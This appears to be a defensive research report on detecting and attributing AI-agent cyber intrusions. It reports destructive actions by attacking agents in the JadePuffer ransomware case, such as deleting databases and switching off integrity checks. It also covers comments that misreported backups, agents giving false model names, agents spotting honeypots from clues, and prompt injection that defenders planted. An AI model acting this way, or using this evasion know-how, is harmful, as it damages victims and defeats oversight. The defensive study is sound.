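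How long an indicator stays useful depends on the attacker. Jakusz (2025), in *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention*, studied campaigns by three state-linked groups between 2014 and 2024. Domains used by APT10, a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security, lasted 591 days on average. The median for APT29, a Russian group, was 40 days, so a month's delay would use up most of the life of a typical APT29 domain.

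File hashes lasted longer than domains for all three groups, even though hashes are the easiest indicator to change, which suggests attackers often didn't bother to change them. But Jakusz measured a hash's lifetime from the first and last time anyone submitted the file to VirusTotal, a public scanning service. If a researcher uploaded an old sample years later, it would have looked as if the attackers were still using it.

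### Reuse and speed

A simple model separates the damage done by unique attacks from the damage done by fast ones. Suppose that an attacker plans to hit N organisations and has hit k of them by the time an indicator reaches the others. A share s of the organisations use the indicator, and a share r of the later attacks reuse whatever it describes. Then

attacks averted = r × s × (N − k).

Here are four cases with N = 100 and s = 0.5 (the numbers are invented):

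| Share of later attacks that reuse it (r) | Targets hit before it arrives (k) | Attacks averted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 90 | 0.25 |

The warning in the second row arrives early enough to help, but it describes something the attacker rarely uses again. In the third row, the warning describes something the attacker nearly always uses, but it arrives after most of the victims have been hit.

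Faster sharing can't make up for a low r. If r is 0.05, a warning sent immediately after the first attack averts 0.05 × 0.5 × 99 ≈ 2.5 attacks, hardly more than the 2 it averts if it arrives after 20 attacks.

When r is high, though, speed matters a great deal. The VAPOR PANDA campaign targeted about 200 organisations in 11 days, or about 18 a day. Suppose the attacks were evenly spaced, r was 0.9 and half the targets used the indicator. A warning that took an hour would prevent about 90 attacks, and one that took a day would prevent about 82. A warning that took ten days, as long as the slowest blocking that Galloway and colleagues observed, would prevent about eight, and one that took a month would prevent none.

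Defenders usually share several indicators from one attack, which raises the chance that at least one will recur. If each of ten indicators has a 5% chance of recurring in a later attack, and these chances are independent, at least one will recur in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of later attacks. With k = 20, sharing all ten would avert 16 attacks instead of two. But the chances probably aren't independent, because an agent that builds a new set of tools for each target changes many indicators at once.

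The model also assumes that a block ends the attack. A human attacker whose server stops working might give up or lose a day, but ARTEX agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes. Against agents like these, r should include only attacks that reuse something they can't easily do without.

### Is every target now patient zero?

John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCOUNTER, thinks r is heading towards zero. In an interview with Pandagle (2025), *As Organizations Fall Into Patient Zero Mode*, he argued that AI can now produce new tools and methods for a specific victim. Each victim then becomes "patient zero", the first known case of that attack, and knowledge of earlier attacks is of little use.

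Watters presents one-off attacks as the last step in a long progression, in which attackers varied first their viruses, then the servers that distributed them, and then their malware more generally. By 2015, according to Watters, 80% of the malware anyone saw was new. Defenders could still rely on attackers to repeat their techniques, but Watters expects AI to end that too. Shimel, in *How AI-Enabled Adversaries Are Breaking the Threat Intel Playbook*, summarises a later version of the argument, in which threat intelligence depends on attackers reusing things and on defenders having enough time to distribute a defence.

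*Rethinking the Cyber Kill Chain in the AI-era* (Goel, 2026) draws almost the opposite conclusion. Goel accepts that an agent can complete an intrusion before its victim can respond, but argues that the attacker then moves on to similar organisations, which often run the same software set up in the same way. The steps may differ from one victim to the next, but according to Goel the exploit, the infrastructure and the attacker stay the same. So even if defenders no longer have time to respond between the stages of one attack, later victims still have time to prepare if the first can warn them within hours.

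Watters and Goel both have a commercial interest in this question. Watters's company sells intelligence tailored to each customer, which is worth more if general feeds stop working. Watters also helped build the older model at a previous company, iSIGHT, and is now criticising a method that once made money for that company. Goel is chief executive of Cyware, which sells software for sharing threat intelligence. The vendors that report recurring tools and servers often sell feeds too.

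The campaigns of 2026 support Goel on exploits and frameworks, but less on infrastructure, because addresses changed so often. Watters is probably right about new scripts and the exact wording of commands, but the stronger claim that the whole method is new each time doesn't match what investigators found. That claim was partly a forecast that attacks reusing old methods would become a smaller and smaller share of the total, which could still come true with more capable agents.

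Much of the disagreement goes away if r has a different value for each layer of an attack. In the same campaign, a file hash might have an r of 0.05 and an unpatched flaw an r of 0.9. Defenders can then choose to share what recurs.

### What to share when hashes don't help

| What defenders can share | Why it may still help | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | Many organisations run the same software | Recipients must fix the flaw before the attacker arrives |
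| Behavioural rules | Intruders with similar goals need some similar steps | Recipients need suitable telemetry, and their normal activity differs |
| Decoy designs | A decoy can catch an attack that nobody has seen before | Attackers can study a published design |
| Model and harness fingerprints | Many attackers use the same model or framework | Legitimate users may run it too |

The feed studies measured only addresses, domains and hashes, so they don't show how well any of these would work.

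Exploited vulnerabilities seem to be the most useful thing to share. An organisation that fixes a flaw is protected from every attack that needs it, however unusual the rest of the attack is, and doesn't have to recognise the attacker. If no fix exists yet, defenders can share a signature for the bytes that any exploit of the flaw must contain. Fixing a flaw still takes time, though. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a US directive of June 2026 gives civilian federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. That is fast for a large organisation, but at VAPOR PANDA's pace an attacker could reach about 55 targets in three days.

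Behavioural rules are harder to share than hashes. A hash means the same thing on every network, but a rule that reports any program copying a whole database might cause one false alarm a month at a law firm and hundreds at a company that makes hourly backups. The recipient has to test the rule on its own records first, which increases k, and some recipients don't keep the necessary records, which reduces s. Watters told Pandagle that defenders had begun to use AI to write and deploy detection rules from new intelligence, which may reduce this delay.

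Decoys can work even when r is low, because they don't depend on matching an earlier attack. One organisation could tell others what kinds of decoys agents interact with, and each could then build its own version with different names and contents. If everyone installed the same decoy, attackers would need to learn to recognise it only once.

A fingerprint that identifies the model or harness could link attacks that share no files or servers. But many people who run ARTEX are legitimate testers, so a match is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that an attack is under way.

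Defenders also have to decide how widely to share. A public list reaches more organisations, which raises s, but attackers can read it and replace anything on it, which lowers r. Paid vendors vet their customers partly for this reason. Bouwman and colleagues quote a director at CrowdStrike who said that an attacker detected on one machine has to scrap all of its offensive infrastructure. That penalty shrinks as agents make rebuilding cheaper, although the attacker still has to obtain new servers. Private sharing therefore makes most sense for details that an attacker can easily change. It makes less sense for flaws, because an attacker who learns that defenders are fixing one can do little except try to exploit it sooner.

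### The US sharing law

*The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a briefing by the US Congress's research service (CRS), explains that the act lets companies share information about threats and defences with each other and the federal government. The act protects companies from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits, and exempts what they share from public disclosure laws. In return, they must remove personal information. The government also runs an automated system that sends threat indicators directly to participants' machines, though most of these indicators come from government agencies.

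The act is in force as of early December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It has already lapsed twice:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The act's original ten-year term ran out |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extended it to the end of January |
| 31 January 2026 | It lapsed again |
| 3 February 2026 | A new law extended it to 30 September |
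| September 2026 | Congress extended it to 11 December |

The February law applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That may help a company that shared during a lapse, but it couldn't have reassured one still deciding then whether to share.

A long-term renewal of the act has support from both parties. In July, the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups have pressed Congress to renew the act. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. Paul wants any long-term renewal to stop officials from pressing social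 media companies to restrict speech.

It isn't clear how much harm the lapses have done. CRS warned that companies might share less without the act and that the market for security services could collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that there hadn't been "too much change", although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, that some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse. Both accounts could be accurate, because Daniel mostly sees companies that have already committed to sharing.

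Sharing under the act is voluntary for everyone, including AI developers. A separate 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents and ransom payments, but the rule implementing it missed its October 2025 deadline. Bureaucracy Times reported in late November that the White House had been reviewing the rule since 1 October.

The act also predates generative AI and doesn't mention AI. The government's automated system counts a newly identified technique as an indicator, so the act probably covers many behavioural rules. It's less clear whether it covers a fingerprint of a commercial AI model, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to share one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 20 November that experts see uncertainty about liability as a major reason companies hesitate to share information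 about AI tools. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what defenders need for AI, but he wants Congress to add new ones, such as for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

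## What still gives an intruding AI agent away?

An AI agent that writes new code for every step still has to connect from somewhere, report back to somebody and recover from its own mistakes, all of which leaves traces. Some traces show only that there is an intruder, but others show that the intruder is an agent, so the defender can expect quick changes of plan and choose traps that might work against it.

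### Six hundred payloads and one server

The JadePuffer extortion attack of June 2026 left traces of both kinds. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent first entered a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, through a known flaw that let anyone run code there. It searched the server for passwords and keys, then used the server to attack a second machine that held a company's databases. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration settings, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and started deleting whole databases.

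The agent sent more than 600 different *payloads* (pieces of code that an attacker sends to a machine to run), so a signature for any one of them would have missed most of the others. But they all arrived through the same flaw and in the same encoding. The agent also made the Langflow server contact a command server every 30 minutes, a regular signal called a *beacon*. The command server had the same address as the machine used for the break-in, so blocking that address at the firewall would have stopped both the break-in and the beacon.

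After Sysdig published these details on 1 July, the attacker returned to the same Langflow server with better tools. The table draws on the comparison in *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026).

| | First attack | Second attack | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Over 600 different payloads | New scripts and a compiled ransomware program, ENCFORGE | Yes |
| Targets | Settings and databases on one server | About 180 types of file, including AI models | Yes |
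| Command server | First server | Second server | Yes |
| Way in | Langflow flaw | Langflow flaw | No |
| Address the attack came from | First address | First address | No |
| Contact email for the ransom | First email | First email | No |
| Response to failure | A working fix 31 seconds after a failed login | Repeated rewrites of its scripts over about five and a half minutes | No |

The attacker was still using an address that Sysdig had already published. A company that blocked the address after reading the first report would have refused this attacker's first connection, so even the most easily changed kind of indicator was worth sharing.

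ENCFORGE was new, and common threat intelligence tools did not recognise its hash. But it is a fixed program, so Sysdig could write a signature from its source code's folder names, which stay in the program when the attacker recompiles it. The operator had moved from throwaway code to a reusable tool, which gives defenders more to match. One likely reason for the change is reliability. In the first attack, the agent displayed the encryption key once and never saved it, so the victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying. ENCFORGE locks its key so that only the attacker can unlock it.

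Sysdig probably saw more than an ordinary victim would have, because the Langflow server appears to have been a decoy. Neither report says it was, but Clark mentions a stolen file saved "inside the jail" and text that somebody had planted for the agent to read.

### How much did the agent do by itself?

Clark's best evidence that a model was directing the attack is how it recovered from a mistake:

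| Time | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | Created an administrator account, probably with a blank password record |
| 19:34:36 | Tried to log in and failed |
| 19:34:48 | Tried a default password and prepared a simpler one for its own account |
| 19:35:07 | Deleted the account and recreated it by a different method |
| 19:35:18 | Logged in |

The fix at 19:35:07 was 15 lines long, and Clark argues that a person would need far more than 31 seconds to find the cause and write the code. An ordinary script could respond faster, but only if its author had foreseen this failure. The agent also solved several unrelated problems. When a file store replied in an unexpected format, the next payload could read that format, and when links between databases prevented a deletion, the agent switched off the check that enforced them. A person with a coding assistant might manage one such repair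 in half a minute, but would struggle to keep up that pace for a whole attack.

Clark gives three other arguments. The payloads were full of comments, the agent acted on the planted text, and the ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, but it is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, so the operator might have supplied it. Clark doesn't settle which, so the address is weak evidence of autonomy.

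Press reports that said no human was involved in the attack exaggerated. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* quotes Clark's later explanation that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers. Somebody had also obtained the database password separately and given it to the agent. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who worries that people will blame the model and forget its operator. Walton considers the operator an amateur because nobody made sure that the key was saved or that the ransom would reach the right wallet.

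After the first attack, ZeroFox, another security company, judged that payloads written by agents were unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that didn't work. That was a fair description at the time, but ENCFORGE fixed the problem with the key within weeks. None of these objections contradicts the claim that a model chose the individual steps.

### Comments and names

The agent's comments explained what each step was for, even in single-line commands it would use only once. One comment listed the databases most worth deleting. Unit 42 found similar notes in the scripts of other agents. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) recommends searching scripts and command lines for explanations near risky operations, such as encryption or mass deletion.

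Defenders can do this only if they record the full text of commands, and they may have to decode it first, as with JadePuffer. Because attacks are rare and legitimate coding agents write the same kind of comments, most heavily commented scripts on a company's network will be harmless ones from its own staff and their assistants. A comment is more suspicious where nobody should be writing code, such as in a request to a public web server.

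Trent argues that attackers would find it hard to remove the comments while keeping the agent effective, but gives no data. A careful attacker could probably remove them easily, because comments don't affect how code runs and software can delete them automatically.

Comments are also unreliable evidence of what happened. JadePuffer's agent wrote that it had already backed up the databases it was about to delete, but Sysdig found no sign of a backup. The encryption named in the ransom note was stronger than what the database uses by default. An investigator who believed these statements might tell a company that criminals had its customers' data when they had only destroyed it.

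Frameworks also leave names behind. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) lists the word "artex" in file names and in the labels that identify a browser. The notice, dated 5 December, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. It also warns of labels that combine the victim's own domain name with reassuring words such as "authorized". Operators often tell a model that an attack is a permitted security test, and the model may be copying that story into its traffic. Real security testers use similar words, so a defender should check whether anyone has ordered a test. Attackers can change these names about as easily as they can delete comments.

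### Prompts and keys inside malware

Malware that uses a commercial model while it runs needs an access key, which works like a password for the provider's service. It usually contains its prompts too. In 2025 SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, showed that defenders can search files for both. Keys from the large providers follow recognisable patterns, so defenders can find them with a simple signature.

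An API key alone is a poor sign of malware. SentinelLABS found keys in more than 7,000 files from a public scanning service, nearly all of them harmless programs whose developers had carelessly left a key inside. The search also turned up MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that gives an outsider control of a computer. Analysts can learn more from prompts, which describe what a program is supposed to do, but some harmless prompts look alarming. A company's search assistant might be instructed to collect every document it can find, and the malware PROMPTSTEAL gave its model roughly the same instruction.

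A key inside malware also gives defenders a way to stop it. If the provider cancels the key, every copy that depends on it loses access to the model. The key may belong to another victim, since JadePuffer's agent searched the Langflow server for such keys.

This cue is becoming less useful as attackers switch to agents that work from outside the victim's network. These agents' prompts and keys stay on the operator's machines. Sysdig, for example, never saw the ones JadePuffer used. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware doesn't need a key.

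### Speed and rhythm

The FBI's December notice lists three general signs of an agent: quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and the use of credentials it has just found. An intrusion that Alger (2026) reported in May shows the third sign. An agent found cloud credentials on one machine, used them to find a login key, and used that key to reach a database and copy its contents.

A command that arrives within seconds of the last one and depends on its result is stronger evidence of an agent than either feature alone. Speed alone isn't enough, because ordinary scripts are usually faster. In the JadePuffer timeline, the gaps between steps were 12, 12, 19 and 11 seconds, which is slow for a fixed script but very quick for a person who has to understand an error and write new code. JadePuffer's beacon doesn't indicate whether an agent was involved, because ordinary malware also sends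 beacons and many harmless programs check for updates at regular intervals.

Defenders can measure this rhythm from log timestamps. They need to know which accounts belong to legitimate agents, because a company's coding agent also fails, rewrites its command and tries again within seconds. The same rhythm would be alarming on an accountant's account at two in the morning.

A careful attacker can slow an agent down, but if JadePuffer's agent had waited five minutes before each of its 600 payloads, the waiting alone would have taken 50 hours. That delay hardly matters to a spy who wants to stay in a network for months, but it matters more to an extortionist with hundreds of targets, because it gives the first victims time to warn the others. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) mentions intrusions that reached privileged access in under three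 hours.

Current agents are also noisy because they try everything they can reach. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finds their frameworks easy to detect for this reason, but expects this may change if developers design later ones for stealth. A quieter agent would have to try fewer things, so it might miss a way in, such as a forgotten password.

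### Text that only a reader would act on

A scanner looks for fixed patterns, so it doesn't respond to a sentence in ordinary English. A defender can leave such a sentence where an intruder will find it and watch whether anyone acts on it. Sysdig saw JadePuffer's agent do something that made sense only if it had understood a text like this, and saw it again in sessions weeks apart. Clark doesn't say what the text was, which makes the evidence hard to judge.

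Suppose a file on a decoy server contains this note: "The archive password is the name of the street outside our old office, followed by 1987." The file also gives the office's address. An intruder who tries the right password has read and understood the note. A person could do this too, so the defender also checks how long it took. If the intruder enters the password four seconds after opening the file, the intruder is more likely an agent than a person.

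Legitimate agents read such notes too. An assistant that summarises every document on a company's network would find the note, and a persistent one might try the password. The defender can reduce false alarms by putting notes only where the company's own agents have no work to do.

A careful operator can tell an agent to ignore instructions it finds in files, and many models already resist obvious ones. Making an agent ignore useful information is harder. An agent that distrusts every password it finds can't easily move from one machine to the next. JadePuffer's agent searched for files whose names suggested they contained credentials.

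### Decoys for agents

A honeypot inside a company's network produces fewer false alarms than an ordinary detector because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it.

In 2024, Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research built one of the first honeypots for detecting AI agents. It looked like an ordinary server that accepts remote logins. The researchers hid instructions in its responses that only a language model was likely to follow, and timed the attackers' replies to tell agents from people. In about three months, they recorded more than 8.1 million intrusion attempts, of which eight seemed to come from AI agents. Those counts date from early 2025, before frameworks such as ARTEX existed, so they don't indicate how common such agents are now.

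Later researchers tried to delay agents as well as detect them. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reviews a system by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues that uses fake credentials and tasks that lead an agent in circles. It protected all eleven machines in its test. Another system, Mantis, lures an agent to a decoy and feeds it responses that disrupt its work. In the swarm experiment on a simulated water pump controller, decoy forms got agents to describe themselves. Other traps are meant to identify the model behind an agent.

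The agents in most of these tests had no special reason to suspect a trap. In September 2026, Cordeiro and colleagues compared agents given clues for recognising common open-source honeypots with otherwise identical agents given none. Across three models and eleven network setups, the agents with clues identified 97% of the honeypots, and those without identified 19%. The informed agents mistook the real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time, so they were not simply suspicious of everything. Both groups came across nearly the same evidence, but the uninformed agents rarely interpreted it as a sign of deception. The researchers also found that an attacker could disable one type of honeypot and falsify the data that another reported, and they told the developers of both.

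This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a standard honeypot to study attackers on the public internet, because an informed agent will soon leave or supply misleading data. A decoy that only has to raise an alarm inside a company's network is less affected. An agent must connect to a machine before it can work out what the machine is, and if nobody else should ever connect to the decoy, that first connection is enough to raise the alarm.

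The study also tested widely used programs whose flaws other researchers had already published. A company can write its own decoys, or put a fake password in a file on a real server. The fake password involves no software that an agent could examine, and an agent that tries it to see whether it works raises the alarm.

Even a suspicion of decoys may slow attackers down. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 130 professional security testers, in which testers who had heard there might be decoys made less progress, even when they couldn't tell which systems were fake. Nobody has shown that AI agents react the same way.

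### Defences that don't need to recognise anyone

Every cue so far requires the defender to notice something in time. Other defences work against any intruder, whether a person, an agent or a worm. The JadePuffer attacks offered several opportunities to use them:

| Step in the attacks | What would have blocked it |
|---|---|
| Entering through the Langflow flaw | Installing the update |
| Opening a file store with its default password | Changing the password |
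| Logging in to the database as its administrator | Refusing administrator logins from the internet |
| Contacting the command servers | Letting the Langflow server connect only to approved addresses |
| Trying to break out of the isolated compartment in which Langflow ran | Denying Langflow access to the controls for such compartments, which it doesn't need |

All of these flaws were already known. The US government added the Langflow flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025, more than a year before the attack. The agent also tried to exploit a 2021 flaw in the program that managed the victim's settings, and to forge a login with that program's default key, which has been public since 2020.

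According to Clark's account, the forgery failed because the program was using a different key, although the report's conclusions blame an unchanged default key. If Clark's account is right, the precaution worked, but the agent got in another way because it already had the database administrator's password. Blocking one way in is less useful against an intruder that will try all the others.

Suppose a company has ten possible openings and has independently closed each with probability 0.9. A person with time to try only two will fail with probability 0.9², or 81%. An agent that tries all ten will fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To make the agent fail as often as the person, the company would have to close each opening with probability of about 0.98. These numbers are invented, but they show why careless organisations have more to fear from agents, even when the agents use no new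 techniques.

The evidence from Britain fits this. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Martin quotes the agency's conclusion that "nearly everything" it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". The attackers used no new weaknesses. But the NCSC can count only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and noisy attacks on old weaknesses are the easiest to notice, so the true share that good practice would prevent may be lower.

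Limits on outbound connections help even after an intruder has got in. A server that can contact only a short list of approved addresses can't send a beacon to a new command server, however often the attacker replaces it. The same limit would have stopped JadePuffer from using the Langflow server to attack a database elsewhere on the internet. A general-purpose assistant that browses the web for its users is much harder to restrict this way.

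An organisation can also block certain dangerous actions for everyone, including its own administrators. For example, it could keep backups in a system that deletes nothing until seven days after a request, so an extortionist couldn't destroy them on the night of an attack. Because these limits apply to everyone, an intruder gains nothing by varying its code or imitating an employee. They also inconvenience legitimate users, such as an administrator who has to wait a week to free some space, so they work best for actions that are very harmful and seldom urgent.

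Patching helps only against flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. On 1 December the NCSC responded by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and to install updates within hours. If agents start finding new flaws during attacks, the first victim will have no update to install and will have to rely on keeping systems off the internet, restricting outbound connections and keeping backups that nobody can delete quickly.

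## Can a defender tell which model ran an attack?

A defender can often tell which model ran an attack if the agent visits a decoy built to identify models and its operator hasn't told it to lie. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, such decoys identified the right model out of 15 in about nine runs out of ten. Most of the correct identifications came from agents that stated which model they were. Agents that gave a false name still left clues in their writing, but writing alone is less reliable.

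### Why a chatbot is easier to identify

A tester can identify the model behind a chatbot by choosing the questions and reading the answers. LLMmap, a 2025 method, sends eight fixed queries and compares the replies with those of known models. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) puts its accuracy at over 95% across 42 model versions. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) proposes similar tests for chatbots that run scams, so that investigators can trace a scam to the company whose model powers it.

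An intruding agent takes its instructions from its operator, so the defender can't question it. Unless the attacker is careless, the defender sees only the requests that reach its systems and the commands that run on them. In one campaign, Unit 42 learned that the attacker was running a DeepSeek model in a harness called Hermes Agent, but only because the attacker had left session logs and configuration files exposed.

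A harness makes identification harder even for a tester who can instruct the agent. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMmap on 24 models inside three coding harnesses, and it identified the right model only 45% to 57% of the time. A harness adds its own instructions and feeds the results of commands back to the model, so the replies depend on more than the tester's queries.

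A defender controls what an intruder finds on its systems. Pasquini and colleagues therefore build decoy services that release something valuable only after the agent has revealed something about itself. They call their system Shibboleth, after the word in the Book of Judges whose pronunciation showed where a speaker came from.

### Which requests tell models apart?

Some requests reveal much more than others about which model sent them. Suppose three models attack the same server, and each has to choose a user name and later write a short note explaining a change. The table gives invented probabilities for each choice.

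| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User name is "admin" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| User name is "root" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Note begins with the time | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Note begins with the reason | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Note begins with the risks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Pasquini and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance, the same quantity that limits how well a detector can separate attacks from normal activity. They define the *discriminative power* of a request g as the expected distance between what two different configurations supply:

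δ(g) = E[TV(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)].

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of responses from configuration i (a model in a harness), and the average is over all pairs of different configurations. For the user name, the three distances are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so δ is about 0.07. For the note, every distance is 0.7, so δ is 0.7. A defender who sees one response and has to choose between two equally likely models can be right at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time. For models A and B, that is 55% with the response to the login prompt and 85% with the note.

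A high average can hide a pair of models that behave alike. Fifteen models form 105 pairs. If a request separated 104 pairs perfectly and the remaining pair not at all, δ would still be 0.99, but the defender could only guess between the two models in that pair.

Nobody knows the true distributions for real agents, so the researchers estimate how well a decoy works by simulating attacks on it. An agent running Claude Opus 5 designs the decoy, and other agents attack it. A judge agent then tries to sort the recorded attacks by model without seeing the labels. Each attacking agent also answers questions afterwards about whether it suspected a trap, and another agent revises the design. The researchers expect to repeat this process because any deception becomes less effective once attackers know about it.

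### A decoy that demands paperwork

One of the decoys uses MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An attack on it goes like this:

1. The agent finds a server that appears to hold passwords and keys for a group of electrical substations.
2. To open a session, the agent has to declare which model it runs on. The server rejects placeholders and the names of retired models. It explains the format it needs but gives no example, because agents would copy it.
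3. The agent requests the keys for one substation. The server requires three texts in return: a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change.
4. The agent writes the texts, each of which has to be different and at least 80 characters long.
5. The server accepts the last text and releases the keys.

The request for a model name looks plausible because MCP lets a server request use of the agent's model. A second decoy imitates an office that approves changes through A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. A third decoy is a server that accepts remote logins and requires only a declaration.

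Across the three decoys, 95% of the agents declared a name, but 32% gave at least one false name, although nobody had told them to lie. Most of the false names were placeholders or belonged to retired models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. One agent running Claude Sonnet 5 gave six old names before its own. The researchers therefore use the first well-formed name that is not on a list of common false names. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they used the first name given.

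Some agents put "openrouter", a service that resells access to models, in front of the model's name, which suggests they copied the name from their harness's settings. An agent whose settings don't name the model may be unable to declare it accurately.

Requiring the name as part of the protocol worked much better than ordering the agent to reveal it. Pasquini and colleagues also tried *prompt injection*, in which a defender plants text that poses as an instruction from the agent's user. Agents gave their true name in 14 of 15 runs when the protocol required it, but in none of the 30 runs that used a published injection. All the agents recognised the injection as an attempt to manipulate them, and many concluded that the server was a trap.

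### Recognising a model's writing

The texts in step 4 give the defender a second source of evidence, because models differ in their wording and in which details they include. Shibboleth compares these texts with earlier ones from known models:

1. It collects whatever the agent wrote freely and leaves out identifiers and other values that the server dictated.
2. It breaks each word into *character n-grams*, here all sequences of two to five characters. "Rollback" contains "ro", "rol", "roll", "ol" and so on.
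3. It counts the n-grams and gives more weight to those that occur in few texts. Each text becomes a long list of numbers.
4. It averages the lists from one attack to get that attack's fingerprint, f.
5. It compares f with a template for each known model, which is the average fingerprint of that model's recorded attacks.

If μ is the average of all the recorded fingerprints and Tₘ is the template for model m, the classifier chooses the model with the largest value of

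cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ).

Subtracting μ removes what all the models' texts have in common, such as the word "substation". The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose there were only two n-grams and, after subtraction, the attack was (3, 1), model A's template was (2, 1) and model B's was (−1, 2). The cosines would be 0.99 and −0.14, so the classifier would choose model A.

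More complex classifiers did no better than the nearest-template classifier on the models they had learned, and did worse on new ones. Adding a model to the nearest-template classifier requires only a few recorded attacks. But the classifier always chooses the nearest template, so it will attribute an attack by an unlisted model to a listed one.

The combined rule uses the declared name if it is valid and the writing otherwise. Pasquini and colleagues tested it on seven kinds of attack task, from finding vulnerabilities to gaining access unnoticed, mostly in three harnesses. They also left out one task or harness at a time when building the templates, to test whether the classifier still worked on a task or harness the templates didn't cover.

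| Decoy | Evidence | Familiar tasks and harnesses | Unseen task | Unseen harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Declaration | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| MCP | Writing | 45% | 36% | 41% |
| MCP | Combined | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| A2A | Declaration | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| A2A | Writing | 54% | 54% | 51% |
| A2A | Combined | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Guessing at random among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing clearly contains information about which model produced it. The right model was also among the classifier's top three matches in 67% of the MCP attacks and 78% of the A2A attacks. But using the writing added only two or three percentage points to the accuracy of relying on the agents' declarations alone. The combined accuracy of 90% to 92% therefore mostly measures how often agents tell the truth. The classifier's accuracy from writing also depended heavily on the model. It identified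 Grok 4.6 in 81% of attacks and GLM-5.3 in only 21%.

### Recognising the harness

A harness and a model leave different traces because the harness controls what happens to commands and their results. Another decoy, which poses as a system for installing software on a fleet of machines, tests three behaviors of the harness.

*Masking* means hiding secrets in a command's output before the model reads it. The decoy exposes three credentials, each of which some harnesses mask and others don't:

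| Credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Whole | Masked | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part token | Masked | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Masked | Masked | Whole | Whole |

If the agent tries to log in with a shortened version of the two-part token, its harness must be Hermes Agent, at least among these four. If it uses the whole three-part token, its harness must be OpenCode or Claude Code.

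To test *timeouts*, the decoy also holds one request open for 150 seconds. Because the delay is unexpected, the agent usually leaves the harness's default time limit in place. Some harnesses then end the request, while others leave it running and let the model continue with something else. To test *concurrency*, the decoy instructs the agent to check several machines. If the model issues four checks at once, some harnesses run them together and others run them one by one. The defender can tell the difference by whether the requests overlap.

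Each result rules out some harnesses, and the defender keeps those that fit all the results. This method identified the right harness in 92% of runs. Some results depend partly on the model, which can set its own time limit or request one check at a time, so Pasquini and colleagues treat those results as suggestive only. The results they considered decisive were never wrong, but on their own they identified the harness in only 44% of runs. Three of the six failures came from suggestive results, and the other three came from sessions too short to give a result.

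The test covered only four harnesses. Claude Code scored 96%, but it ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the model may have contributed to that score. The rules also rely on default settings, which a new version or an operator can change.

Harnesses also differ in their network traffic. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares how web agents set up encrypted connections, request pages and act in the browser. It ran three open-source agents on the same model, so differences between them can't come from the model.

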